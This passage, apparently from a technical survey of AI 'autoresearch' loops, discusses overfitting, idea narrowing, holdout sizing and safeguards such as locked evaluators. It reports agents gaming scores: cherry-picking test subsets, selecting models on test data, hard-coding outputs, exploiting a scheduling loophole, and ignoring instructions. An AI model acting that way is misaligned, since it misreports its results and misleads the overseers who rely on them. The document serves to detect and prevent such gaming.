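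*BONSAI* (2026) isolates the effect of greedy selection by running the same tree search over skill files with two selection rules. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the score stopped improving after 20 steps, at 0.200, when the search always favoured the highest-scoring file. It reached 0.275 at step 95 when the rule also included a file's potential for further improvement. These scores come from the data used during the search, so some of the later gain may be luck.

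### New edits, old ideas

Keeping more candidates doesn't help much if the agent keeps proposing the same kind of change. In *Beneath the Diff*, Bowei He and colleagues ran autoresearch for 500 steps on four tasks: training a small language model, teaching a model to follow instructions, teaching a model school mathematics, and improving a program that prompts a model to answer questions. They repeated each run at least three times.

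The researchers compared the text of the 20 most recently accepted edits and found that it stayed about equally varied throughout. They also had a language model describe the purpose of each edit in a sentence, then grouped similar descriptions. The number of active groups fell by 50% to 70%.

In the language-model task, the agent first made a mix of changes to the model's design, data and training settings. By step 200, 74% of the accepted edits adjusted the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. In one run, the agent lengthened the schedule's warm-up from 200 steps to 240, then shortened it to 220. The 74% figure relies on a language model's summaries of the edits, but a simple program that inspected the code changes put the share at 71%, so the summaries did not cause the apparent narrowing.

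He and colleagues suggest three causes that reinforce one another. Language models have seen many examples of learning-rate tuning, so they propose it often. Small adjustments also pass the keep-or-discard rule more reliably than major redesigns, which often fail. The agent then reads a history full of accepted adjustments and proposes more of them. Making the model's output more random barely helped, perhaps because it varied the details of the edits more than their purpose.

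By step 300, the average gain inside the loop was 2.0 to 2.6 times the gain on outside tests. In one run of the instruction task that continued to 1,000 steps, the share of the gain that carried over to those tests fell to 31%, compared with 46% at step 300 in the main runs. The pattern was the same in a small trial where an agent tried to speed up ordinary log-analysis software. The number of active ideas fell from 11 to 5 in 150 steps, and 58% of the speed gain carried over to new inputs.

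### Is the gap really overfitting?

The outside tests in the four main tasks were different tests, not just new questions from the same test. For example, the mathematics loop used school word problems, while its outside tests covered science questions and competition mathematics. Getting better at school word problems might help little with either, so some of the gap could be because real improvements did not transfer.

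The researchers' best evidence against this explanation comes from a loop that drew edits at random from a fixed list. The agent had written the list at the start, so it could not adapt its ideas to the scores. Between 74% and 81% of this loop's gains carried over to the same outside tests. Multiplying each reported gain by the share that carried over gives these approximate results at step 300:

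| Task | Plain loop, inside | Plain loop, outside | Random edits, inside | Random edits, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (fall in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Mathematics (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Question answering (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The plain loop gained about twice as much as random edits on the test used inside the loop, but only 2% to 23% more when tested outside it. Random edits also gained less outside the loop. Even if differences between the tests explain that entire drop, the inside test still overstated the plain loop's gains by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9.

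Another check used tests closer to the original tasks. Only 35% of the mathematics gain carried over to a second set of simple word problems, and 42% of the instruction gain carried over to 500 new instructions scored the same way.

Neither check is conclusive. Ten points may represent a different amount of progress on an easy test than on a hard one. An agent might also fix general faults first and then specialise in the target task, which would widen the gap without any overfitting. Testing on new questions from exactly the same source as the search data would distinguish specialisation from overfitting. Still, overfitting probably explains much of the gap, since specialisation should have helped on similar word problems.

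### A remedy in three parts

The researchers' remedy adds three steps to the loop:

1. **Favour neglected ideas.** The agent proposes eight edits, and a program sorts them into categories such as data, architecture and optimiser. It then picks one at random, giving more weight to categories that are rare among recently accepted edits. If half of those edits changed the optimiser and a tenth changed the data, a new data edit gets five times the weight of a new optimiser edit.
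2. **Reject repeats.** The program compares the purpose of each proposal with those of the last 200 accepted edits and drops it if it is too similar to one of them.
3. **Undo gains that don't carry over.** Every ten steps, the program checks the candidate on a separate audit test. If the gain inside the loop exceeds the audit gain by too much, the program restores the last version that passed. The agent learns that this happened but never sees the audit scores.

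Because the third step uses the audit test to steer the search, the researchers kept another set of data that no part of the loop ever read. These are the averages over the four tasks at step 300:

| Loop | Fall in active ideas since step 60 | Gain carried over to audit test | Gain carried over to unread data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68% | 44% | 41% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 28% | 71% | 67% |
| Step 3 only | 55% | 67% | 62% |
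| All three | 21% | 79% | 74% |

The full remedy kept 98% of the plain loop's inside gain and added about 1.4% to the running time on the instruction task. The first two steps provided most of the benefit and used no outside data, so they are worth trying even without an audit test. These results come from small models and a few runs per task, although the improvement appeared on all four tasks.

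Step 3 on its own improved carry-over even though the ideas still narrowed considerably, so a narrow search doesn't have to overfit. Zou and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.01) between the number of distinct solutions an agent tried and its final result. However, their runs lasted only 100 steps and they pooled 18 very different tasks, which could hide a problem that develops later. A fall in variety is a reason to check an outside score, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong, because the search may be working well and concentrating on one good idea.

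### Predicting which change will help

Useful changes also become harder to recognise. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) studied public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. They found that 70% of changes helped in the first two steps, but only 43% did from the sixth step on. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

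Ji and Ding then showed language models pairs of proposed changes and asked which would help more. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a verdict only if the two answers agreed. When few changes had succeeded so far, 82.8% of verdicts were correct. After three or more successes, accuracy fell to 56.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the share of pairs that received a verdict rose from 76% to 85%.

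Showing the models past attempts restored their accuracy, especially when the record was short and relevant. These are the results after three or more successes:

| History shown | Accuracy | Pairs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 85% |
| Everything tried so far | 70.8% | 80% |
| A summary | 80.9% | 78% |
| Similar attempts and whether they worked | 83.5% | 77% |

Adding the recorded reasons for past failures lowered the last figure to 80.6%. A rule that avoided anything resembling a past failure did no better than guessing, because changes that help are often similar to ones that failed. In one run, lowering a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 failed, but raising it in three steps to 0.35 helped.

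The fall in accuracy may have causes other than the accumulated changes. Later decisions involve smaller gains and different kinds of edit, and Ji and Ding warn that they did not assign depth at random. The fall began after only three successes, so it affects short loops as well as long ones.

The live tests are more useful for someone running a loop. On Karpathy's nanochat code, the usual loop improved the score by an average of 7.1% over 100 trials. Proposing five ideas and running the first gave 6.9%. Running the one a model judged best gave 8.4%, and adding the memory of similar attempts raised that to 10.7%. The full method also beat the usual loop on image classification and time-series forecasting. However, all these gains are on the score the loop was optimising, so they don't show whether better selection also reduces overfitting.

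### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Choosing trials well matters more when each one is expensive. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes twelve weeks of work by Amazon's book-recommendation team, covering more than 220 trials on two systems. The first system finds books similar to those a customer has bought. Each of its 60 or so trials took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost hundreds of dollars, so together they probably cost tens of thousands. The second sorts books into a hierarchy of groups. Its trials took 6 to 52 minutes and cost about 760 times less.

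The team doesn't report what share of changes the loops kept. It describes about 65% of the cheaper system's trials as "productive" and the rest as crashes, repeats and marginal adjustments. However, a productive trial might only have ruled something out. The agent on this system tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions included a warning that this caused overfitting.

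The expensive system was scored on how often its six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. Four weeks of manual tuning had reached 3.79%. The loop's best version scored 6.90% on the best of 11 evaluation dates, which gives the reported 1.82-fold improvement. Its average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the manual result. Both figures come from past purchases. Trials with customers were still under way at publication, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the gain holds in use.

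A single agent rewriting the code had stalled at a score of 4.17%. The team added a second agent to fix bugs before each run, and a third to suggest a new direction if the best score had risen by less than 8% over five trials. When the score reached 5.48%, the third agent advised changing the model's input data instead of its design, and the score rose to 5.98% within three trials. The team added these agents one after another, so the extra trials may explain some of the improvement.

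### A stall that looked normal

A loop can also stop improving because something is broken. An engineer writing for O'Reilly left autoresearch running overnight on a rented GPU. It ran 40 trials, of which it kept nine and discarded 28, and the other three crashed. Validation loss fell by 5.9%, but the loop kept none of trials 30 to 38.

The engineer found in the logs that a linter, a program that checks and tidies code, was changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file. The agent missed the change because it checked the version stored in git, not the file that ran. The trials finished normally and returned plausible scores. The engineer puts the loss at four hours of computing. That figure must be rough or include time between trials, since 40 five-minute runs take only 3 hours and 20 minutes.

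The stall was weak evidence of a fault, because nine failures in a row would happen about 10% of the time if every trial had the run's average chance of success, nine in 40. The engineer plans to add a check that compares the file with the agent's intended version just before each run, which would have exposed the change immediately.

Amazon's cheaper system had a more visible failure. Eleven trials in a row failed because the evaluator ran out of time, but the agent continued until a person stepped in.

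### When to stop or restart

The number of consecutive failures that should cause concern depends on how often edits succeed. If each edit has a chance p of success, about 3/p failures in a row have only a 5% chance of happening by luck. At the O'Reilly engineer's success rate, that is about 13 trials. In Karpathy's two-day run, where about 20 of 700 changes helped, it is about 105. Amazon's window of five trials would therefore constantly interrupt a loop like Karpathy's. The success rate tends to fall as a run continues, so the recent rate is a better guide than the overall one.

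When a loop stalls, the easiest response is to rerun the best version and compare its score with the recorded one, to check that the set-up still works. If it does, starting a new run may help more than adding steps. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight agents that worked separately on the same research task and settled on five different groups of ideas. Across the paper's tasks, separate runs levelled off at different scores, and considerable extra computing did not close the gaps.

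The best length for each run is harder to determine. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each, for 200 steps, on several tasks. On the three computer-systems tasks, the methods needed between 40 and 171 steps to reach their best results. With a tenth of the budget, one method did best on a scheduling task with 36 runs of 22 steps, while another did best with four runs of 196. The researchers can't yet predict the best split between the number of runs and their length for a new task. More runs also gave the methods more chances to find loopholes. On another task, two of one method's 40 runs got a record score by scheduling one transaction and skipping the other 99.

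Restarts on the same search data also add to selection luck, so the final comparison needs data that none of the runs used.

A rising score is not enough reason to keep running the loop. He and colleagues tested a version of the plain loop that checked the audit test every ten steps and returned whichever version had scored best on it. Its inside gain was 9% smaller than the plain loop's, but its gain on unread data was about a quarter larger. Stopping when the audit score levels off could also avoid the remaining steps, although a temporary plateau might end a good run early.

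Sometimes restarting a loop won't help because it can't reach the goal. Amazon's team wanted its book groups to meet three standards at once, but none of the 15 runs produced groups that did. The team concluded that the standards conflicted within the model and designed a separate processing step to run after the model.

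## Which safeguards catch false gains, and what do they cost?

Each safeguard catches some false gains and misses others, so a careful team needs several. The holdout often requires the most resources, because detecting a small gain takes thousands of examples and each use makes those examples less reliable.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked evaluator | Edits to the scoring code, answers copied from files | Luck, a metric that rewards the wrong thing | Set-up work |
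| Holdout used once | Selection luck, overfitting, memorised answers | Flaws that affect the search data and holdout alike | Examples that nobody can use again |
| Full trial log | A winner reported without its failed rivals | Errors in the scores themselves | Very little |
| Repeated independent runs | One lucky search mistaken for a typical one | Flaws common to every run | Another full search each time |
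| Limit on what the agent may change | Leaks and tricks that need forbidden edits | Luck among the allowed edits | Good ideas outside the limit |
| Simple search with the same budget | Credit for gains that ordinary tuning would also find | Errors that help both searches | A second search |

### Locking the evaluator and limiting the agent

In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents received 12 scientific prediction tasks as other researchers had published them, with the test data and scoring scripts. The agents gamed the score on five of the tasks. Some reported results for only a favourable part of the test set, and others used test data to choose a model or wrote the final outputs into the code.

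In the main study, the researchers gave the improving agent only training and validation data. A separate agent scored its model on a hidden test set, and a third agent read the logs for cheating and found none in any run across 20 benchmarks. This is some evidence that the runs were clean, because auditing models from three companies each caught all five known cases of cheating from the pilot. Subtler cheating is harder to find, however, and the best judge in *Aligning Autoresearch* missed about a quarter of the gaming commands.

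The researchers also cleaned up the tasks after the pilot, so the locked evaluator may not explain all of the improvement. This work was a large part of the effort. They had to reproduce each published result before the search began, write missing training code for three benchmarks, and set aside validation data for two others. Two people then checked every task.

A team can also restrict what the agent may change. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), the agent could rewrite a neural network but not the data loader or the program that ran the test. It also had to submit a single network of the original type, with no new software packages. Averaging several networks often raises accuracy, so without the single-network rule the score might have risen even if the design had not improved.

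Such limits can exclude useful ideas. Shin's agents found their best forecasting rules only after they broke an instruction to stay with one method.

### Would an ordinary search have done as well?

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine search methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the researchers ran it three times. Some methods could change only 14 settings in the training script, within ranges the researchers chose, while the code-editing agent could rewrite the whole script.

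The best standard method was TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation that learns which settings good trials have in common. These are some of the results, where lower is better and every search started at about 0.991:

| Method | Could change | Average best val_bpb | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
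| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE. But the difference of 0.0002 is only about a tenth of its standard error, so the two tied. TPE was still the better choice, because it needed no language model. The comparison also left out the time the agents spent thinking.

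Random search did badly partly because 56% of its trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% for TPE. Centaur, the researchers' own method, did best by combining a standard optimiser, which proposed most of the trials, with a language model, which could see the optimiser's calculations and proposed about 30%. All these scores come from the search data, so they don't show which gains would transfer.

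*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) later reported a very different ranking. It set nine goals based on the same training code, such as finding the smallest model that still reached a required val_bpb, and allowed each method up to 100 trials per goal. TPE came last of seven methods, six of which used Claude Opus 5. It shrank the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while a simple agent loop that tried one change at a time reached 15.2 million. That loop ranked second overall, ahead of several more elaborate systems.

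TPE could change only a fixed list of settings, which earlier researchers had designed to lower val_bpb. Agents could redesign the model, for example by using one stored layer eight times instead of storing eight layers. An ordinary search like TPE therefore competes well with agents when the remaining gains lie in the settings, but poorly when they require new code.

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on hidden test data. They let Opus 4.6 run standard searches over the settings but forbade any other change. This recovered 40% to 47% of the unrestricted agent's average gain on three of six benchmarks, and 9% to 12% on the other three. On one of the last three, finding volcanic cones in images of Mars, the unrestricted agent had replaced the whole detection model.

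For a fair comparison, the ordinary search also needs the same starting point as the agent. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026), a language model tuned classifiers on eight datasets and seemed to take an early lead. The lead came from a good default configuration, which the program had scored before it called the model. The model's own proposals added 0.40 points on the search data and nothing on the holdout. Random search from the same default overtook the model within 12 trials.

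A simple alternative to a loop that writes whole programs is to ask the language model for many programs and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested this method and a version in which the model builds on earlier attempts. With equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting tested.

### Repeating the whole search

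Comparisons based on one run can be misleading. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, a standard method called CMA-ES scored 0.9741 in its best run and 0.9829 in its worst (lower is better), so a single run could have placed it ahead of TPE's average or behind the code-editing agents. Oved and colleagues found that the method that looked worst on one task after one run was the best after 40 runs.

Repeated runs also show whether a large gain depends on finding one idea. Zhong and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 four times on a power-grid task, and it cut the error by 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%. The two best runs both found a better formula for the model to minimise during training. Someone who needs only one good model can use the best of the four if a holdout confirms it, but anyone deciding whether to pay for another search should expect a cut closer to the average of 48%.

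### Freezing a winner for each type of change

A loop's final program often combines dozens of edits, and a single holdout score doesn't show which of them helped. In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by searching for each type of change separately. They used ten tasks from Matbench, a benchmark for predicting material properties such as stiffness. Four tasks supplied only a material's chemical formula, and six also supplied its crystal structure.

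The study made 701 attempts in seven searches and worked as follows:

1. Set aside part of each dataset as the outer data, which no search could use.
2. Run a separate search of about 100 attempts for each type of change. The agent could edit only the files for that type.
3. Score each attempt by five-fold cross-validation. The evaluator divides the remaining data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part.
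4. Freeze the winning code from each search and record a digital fingerprint of it, so that any later edit would show.
5. For each task, use the cross-validation scores to choose among the frozen winners and the starting program.
6. Score all the alternatives once on the outer data, including those not chosen.

The choice made in step 5 was still the best alternative on the outer data for nine of the ten tasks, when chance would produce about two. The order of any two alternatives also held in 67 of 75 comparisons, or 89.3%, leaving out one tie. The average gains on the outer data varied widely:

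| Information supplied | Type of change | Average gain | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only | Calculated input variables | 6.6% | 4 of 4 |
| Formula only | Prediction method | 6.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Formula only | Numerical codes for elements | 4.8% | 3 of 4 |
| Formula only | Extra training examples | 0.2% | 3 of 4 |
| Formula and structure | Calculated input variables | 14.6% | 5 of 6 |
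| Formula and structure | Prediction method | 7.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Formula and structure | Numerical codes for elements | −3.0% | 3 of 6 |

The last row shows why the researchers tested every winner. New codes for the elements gained 1.4% inside the loop but did worse in that test. A single search over all types of change might have kept them, because larger gains from other changes could have masked the loss.

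The one choice that looked wrong came on the smallest structure dataset, which had 128 outer cases. The task was to predict the energy needed to peel a layer off a crystal. New input variables cut the average error from 42.9 to 38.8 inside the loop but raised it from 25.5 to 26.1 on the outer data. With so few outer cases, choosing the new variables may still have been right.

Ning and colleagues then combined the frozen input variables and prediction method for the structure tasks, without further tuning. The average gain was 26.3%, up from 19.0% for the best single change on each task. They chose to do this after seeing the outer results, so the outer data were no longer a fully independent test. But they tried only one combination and it improved results on all six tasks, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

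Separate searches need a larger total budget, since each type of change needs its own. They also miss changes that help only when made together, unless someone combines them afterwards.

### A threshold that rises with the number of trials

A full trial log lets a loop correct for luck while it is still running. Gençay's trading loop did this with its threshold for accepting a strategy, which multiplies the standard deviation of the scores so far by an allowance for luck. Mediocre near-copies can lower that threshold. When one trial with an exactly average score follows N others, Gençay derives

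```
relative change in threshold ≈ −(1 / 2N) × (1 − 1 / ln N)
```

After 100 trials, this is −0.005 × 0.78, so the threshold falls by about 0.4%. It falls because the standard deviation drops by 0.5%, while the allowance for luck rises by only 0.1%.

One such trial has little effect, but an agent can easily produce dozens. Gençay took the records of 12 real searches and inserted 30 near-copies with roughly average scores after the first 30 trials. The threshold typically fell by 0.18, a meaningful amount for a Sharpe ratio.

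Gençay's first defence, a minimum for the standard deviation, reduced the typical fall to 0.05. The second, a threshold that can never fall, blocked the trick completely, but a few unusual trials can raise that threshold for the rest of the search and may cause a good strategy to fail.

Of the 37 searches that used the threshold, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. None of the strategies selected in either group had a Sharpe ratio clearly above zero on later data, so the 36 rejections were reasonable. The one strategy that passed the threshold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

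Gençay also tried stopping a search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials instead of about 103, which cut the model fees from about $1.80 to $0.10. The strategies they selected did about as well on later data, though the uncertainty is large.

This case favoured stopping early because the longer searches found nothing reliable either. A search that stops after eight trials would miss a good idea that appears on the fiftieth. Gençay's study tested no strategy known to have a real advantage, so it can't show how often the threshold or the stopping rule would reject one.

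### When a gate checks only the form of a change

Some loops have no score for each edit, so they check the reasons given for the edit instead. "Admitted Is Not Effective", by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, studied coding agents that learned rules this way and found no measurable benefit. The check on each proposed rule required that it cite real review comments, that those comments show the problem in two separate changes, and that the rule not contradict the agents' basic instructions.

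These checks worked as designed, and in a trial the gate rejected a deliberately unsupported rule all five times. But on held-out issues, the accepted rules turned five failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, a difference that could be due to chance.

The log recorded why the gate accepted each rule but not whether the rule later helped, so the loop had no evidence for deleting any of them. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues propose labelling each rule with the problem it is meant to reduce. The gate would rerun the relevant tasks, accept the rule only if the problem became less common, and remove it if the effect faded.

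That would test the right thing, but the reviewing agent's output is so noisy that each test would need about 225 paired reruns. Given identical instructions and the same issues, the agent left 24 comments in one pass and 39 in another.

### How many holdout examples does a 2-point gain need?

When each answer is right or wrong, the best design is to test both versions on the same examples. The number needed is then

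```
examples = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²
```

Here g is the real gain and d is the share of examples that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a 5% significance test, as in the earlier calculation for program timings. For a gain of 2 points, g is 0.02:

| Examples whose result changes (d) | Holdout examples needed |
|---|---|
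| 4% | about 780 |
| 10% | about 2,000 |
| 20% | about 3,900 |

If staff at the email shop take a minute to label each message, labelling 2,000 takes 33 hours. Testing the two prompts on different emails would require about 7,100 emails for each prompt if the old one is right 75% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that using the same examples for both models typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15. Testing four frozen winners instead of one, with the same overall protection against lucky results, raises the number of labelled emails needed from 2,000 to about 2,800.

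The main drawback of a small holdout is that the user misses real improvements. If a prompt changes 10% of the results and produces a real gain of 2 points, a test on 100 emails will miss the gain at least nine times in ten. Even a test on 2,000 emails will miss a real gain of 1 point about 70% of the time.

Strict tests don't always slow a search down, because they also keep out harmful edits. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed how SkillOpt accepts edits to a skill file. Its rule counts how many examples an edit fixes and how many it breaks. An edit that fixes eight and breaks none passes, since chance alone would produce that result about once in 256 tries. Fixing five and breaking three isn't enough, although the average score rises.

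SAGE also limits how many working answers an edit may break. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it broke fewer working answers than SkillOpt's usual rule, and its final score was higher in all 20. But it tests each edit separately, so it can still accept false gains when a loop tries many edits on the same examples.

### What happens after someone reads the holdout?

If the winner fails on the holdout and the team improves it in response, the holdout has become search data, and the next winner has to be tested on a new one. Zhang's trading system enforces this by recording the attempt before it opens the data. The shop can create a new holdout by labelling more emails, but a trader may have to wait years for enough new prices.

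A team can test more finalists on a large holdout if it reveals only whether each one passed. Suppose it tests ten in sequence. There is one possible first finalist, two possible second finalists (depending on whether the first passed), four possible third finalists and so on, for a total of 1,023. Dividing the 5% chance of a false pass among all of them raises the number of examples needed from 2,000 to about 6,000. Ten separate holdouts with the same overall protection would need about 33,000.

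Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, build a full procedure, called REUSE, on this principle. Like Thresholdout and the Ladder, it limits what the search learns from the data. It becomes stricter as the search continues:

```
smallest detectable gain ≈ √(2 × d × L / n)
```

Here n is the number of examples, and L grows with the number of rounds, candidates and accepted changes. With 10,000 examples, eight candidates a round, d = 10% and a 5% overall chance of any false acceptance, the smallest gain the procedure can detect in the first round is about 1.2 points. By round 200, after ten accepted changes, the smallest detectable gain is about 4.0 points. A long search will therefore reject many real but small improvements near its end.

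Sun and colleagues tested this in 200-round searches, in which a language model improved a program that classifies types of forest. REUSE accepted no false improvements, while they made up as much as 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules. The final accuracy with REUSE was within 0.04 points of the best rival's. The result may not hold for smaller tests, because both evaluation sets had at least 2,000 examples.

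A holdout can also fail to match real use. Chen and colleagues had their agents train each candidate for ten minutes, then retrained six of the winners for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the starting program for more than 40 minutes, but all six finished behind it. Some had learning rates that fell almost to zero within half an hour, which suits a short run but leaves little learning for the rest of a long one. The longer runs exposed this problem, which testing on more text would not have done.

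### A protocol in order of use

1. Write down the metric, the requirements that every candidate must meet, the smallest gain worth having and the maximum number of trials.
2. Calculate the holdout size from that smallest gain and set the data aside. Use later dates for forecasts and trading, and keep closely related examples together.
3. Lock the evaluator, then log in with the agent's permissions and try to edit it or open the answers.
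4. Score the unchanged starting version about ten times to measure the noise.
5. Run a simple search from the same starting point with the same budget. If its gain is large enough, stop there.
6. Run the agent's loop at least three times, and log every trial, including crashes. In long runs, favour neglected kinds of change and check progress on a separate audit test.
7. Choose one finalist using only the search data, and freeze its code.
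8. Read the finalist's edits before opening the holdout. Look for special cases, information from the future and missing features.
9. Score the finalist and the starting version once on the same holdout examples, under the conditions of real use. Count the answers fixed and broken as well as the average gain.
10. If the finalist fails, keep the old version and collect new data before trying again. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a search for cheaper ways to run agents, follows the same rule and rejects a candidate that fails on the holdout without tuning it further.
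11. If the finalist passes, introduce it to a small share of real users or cases first, and keep the old version ready.
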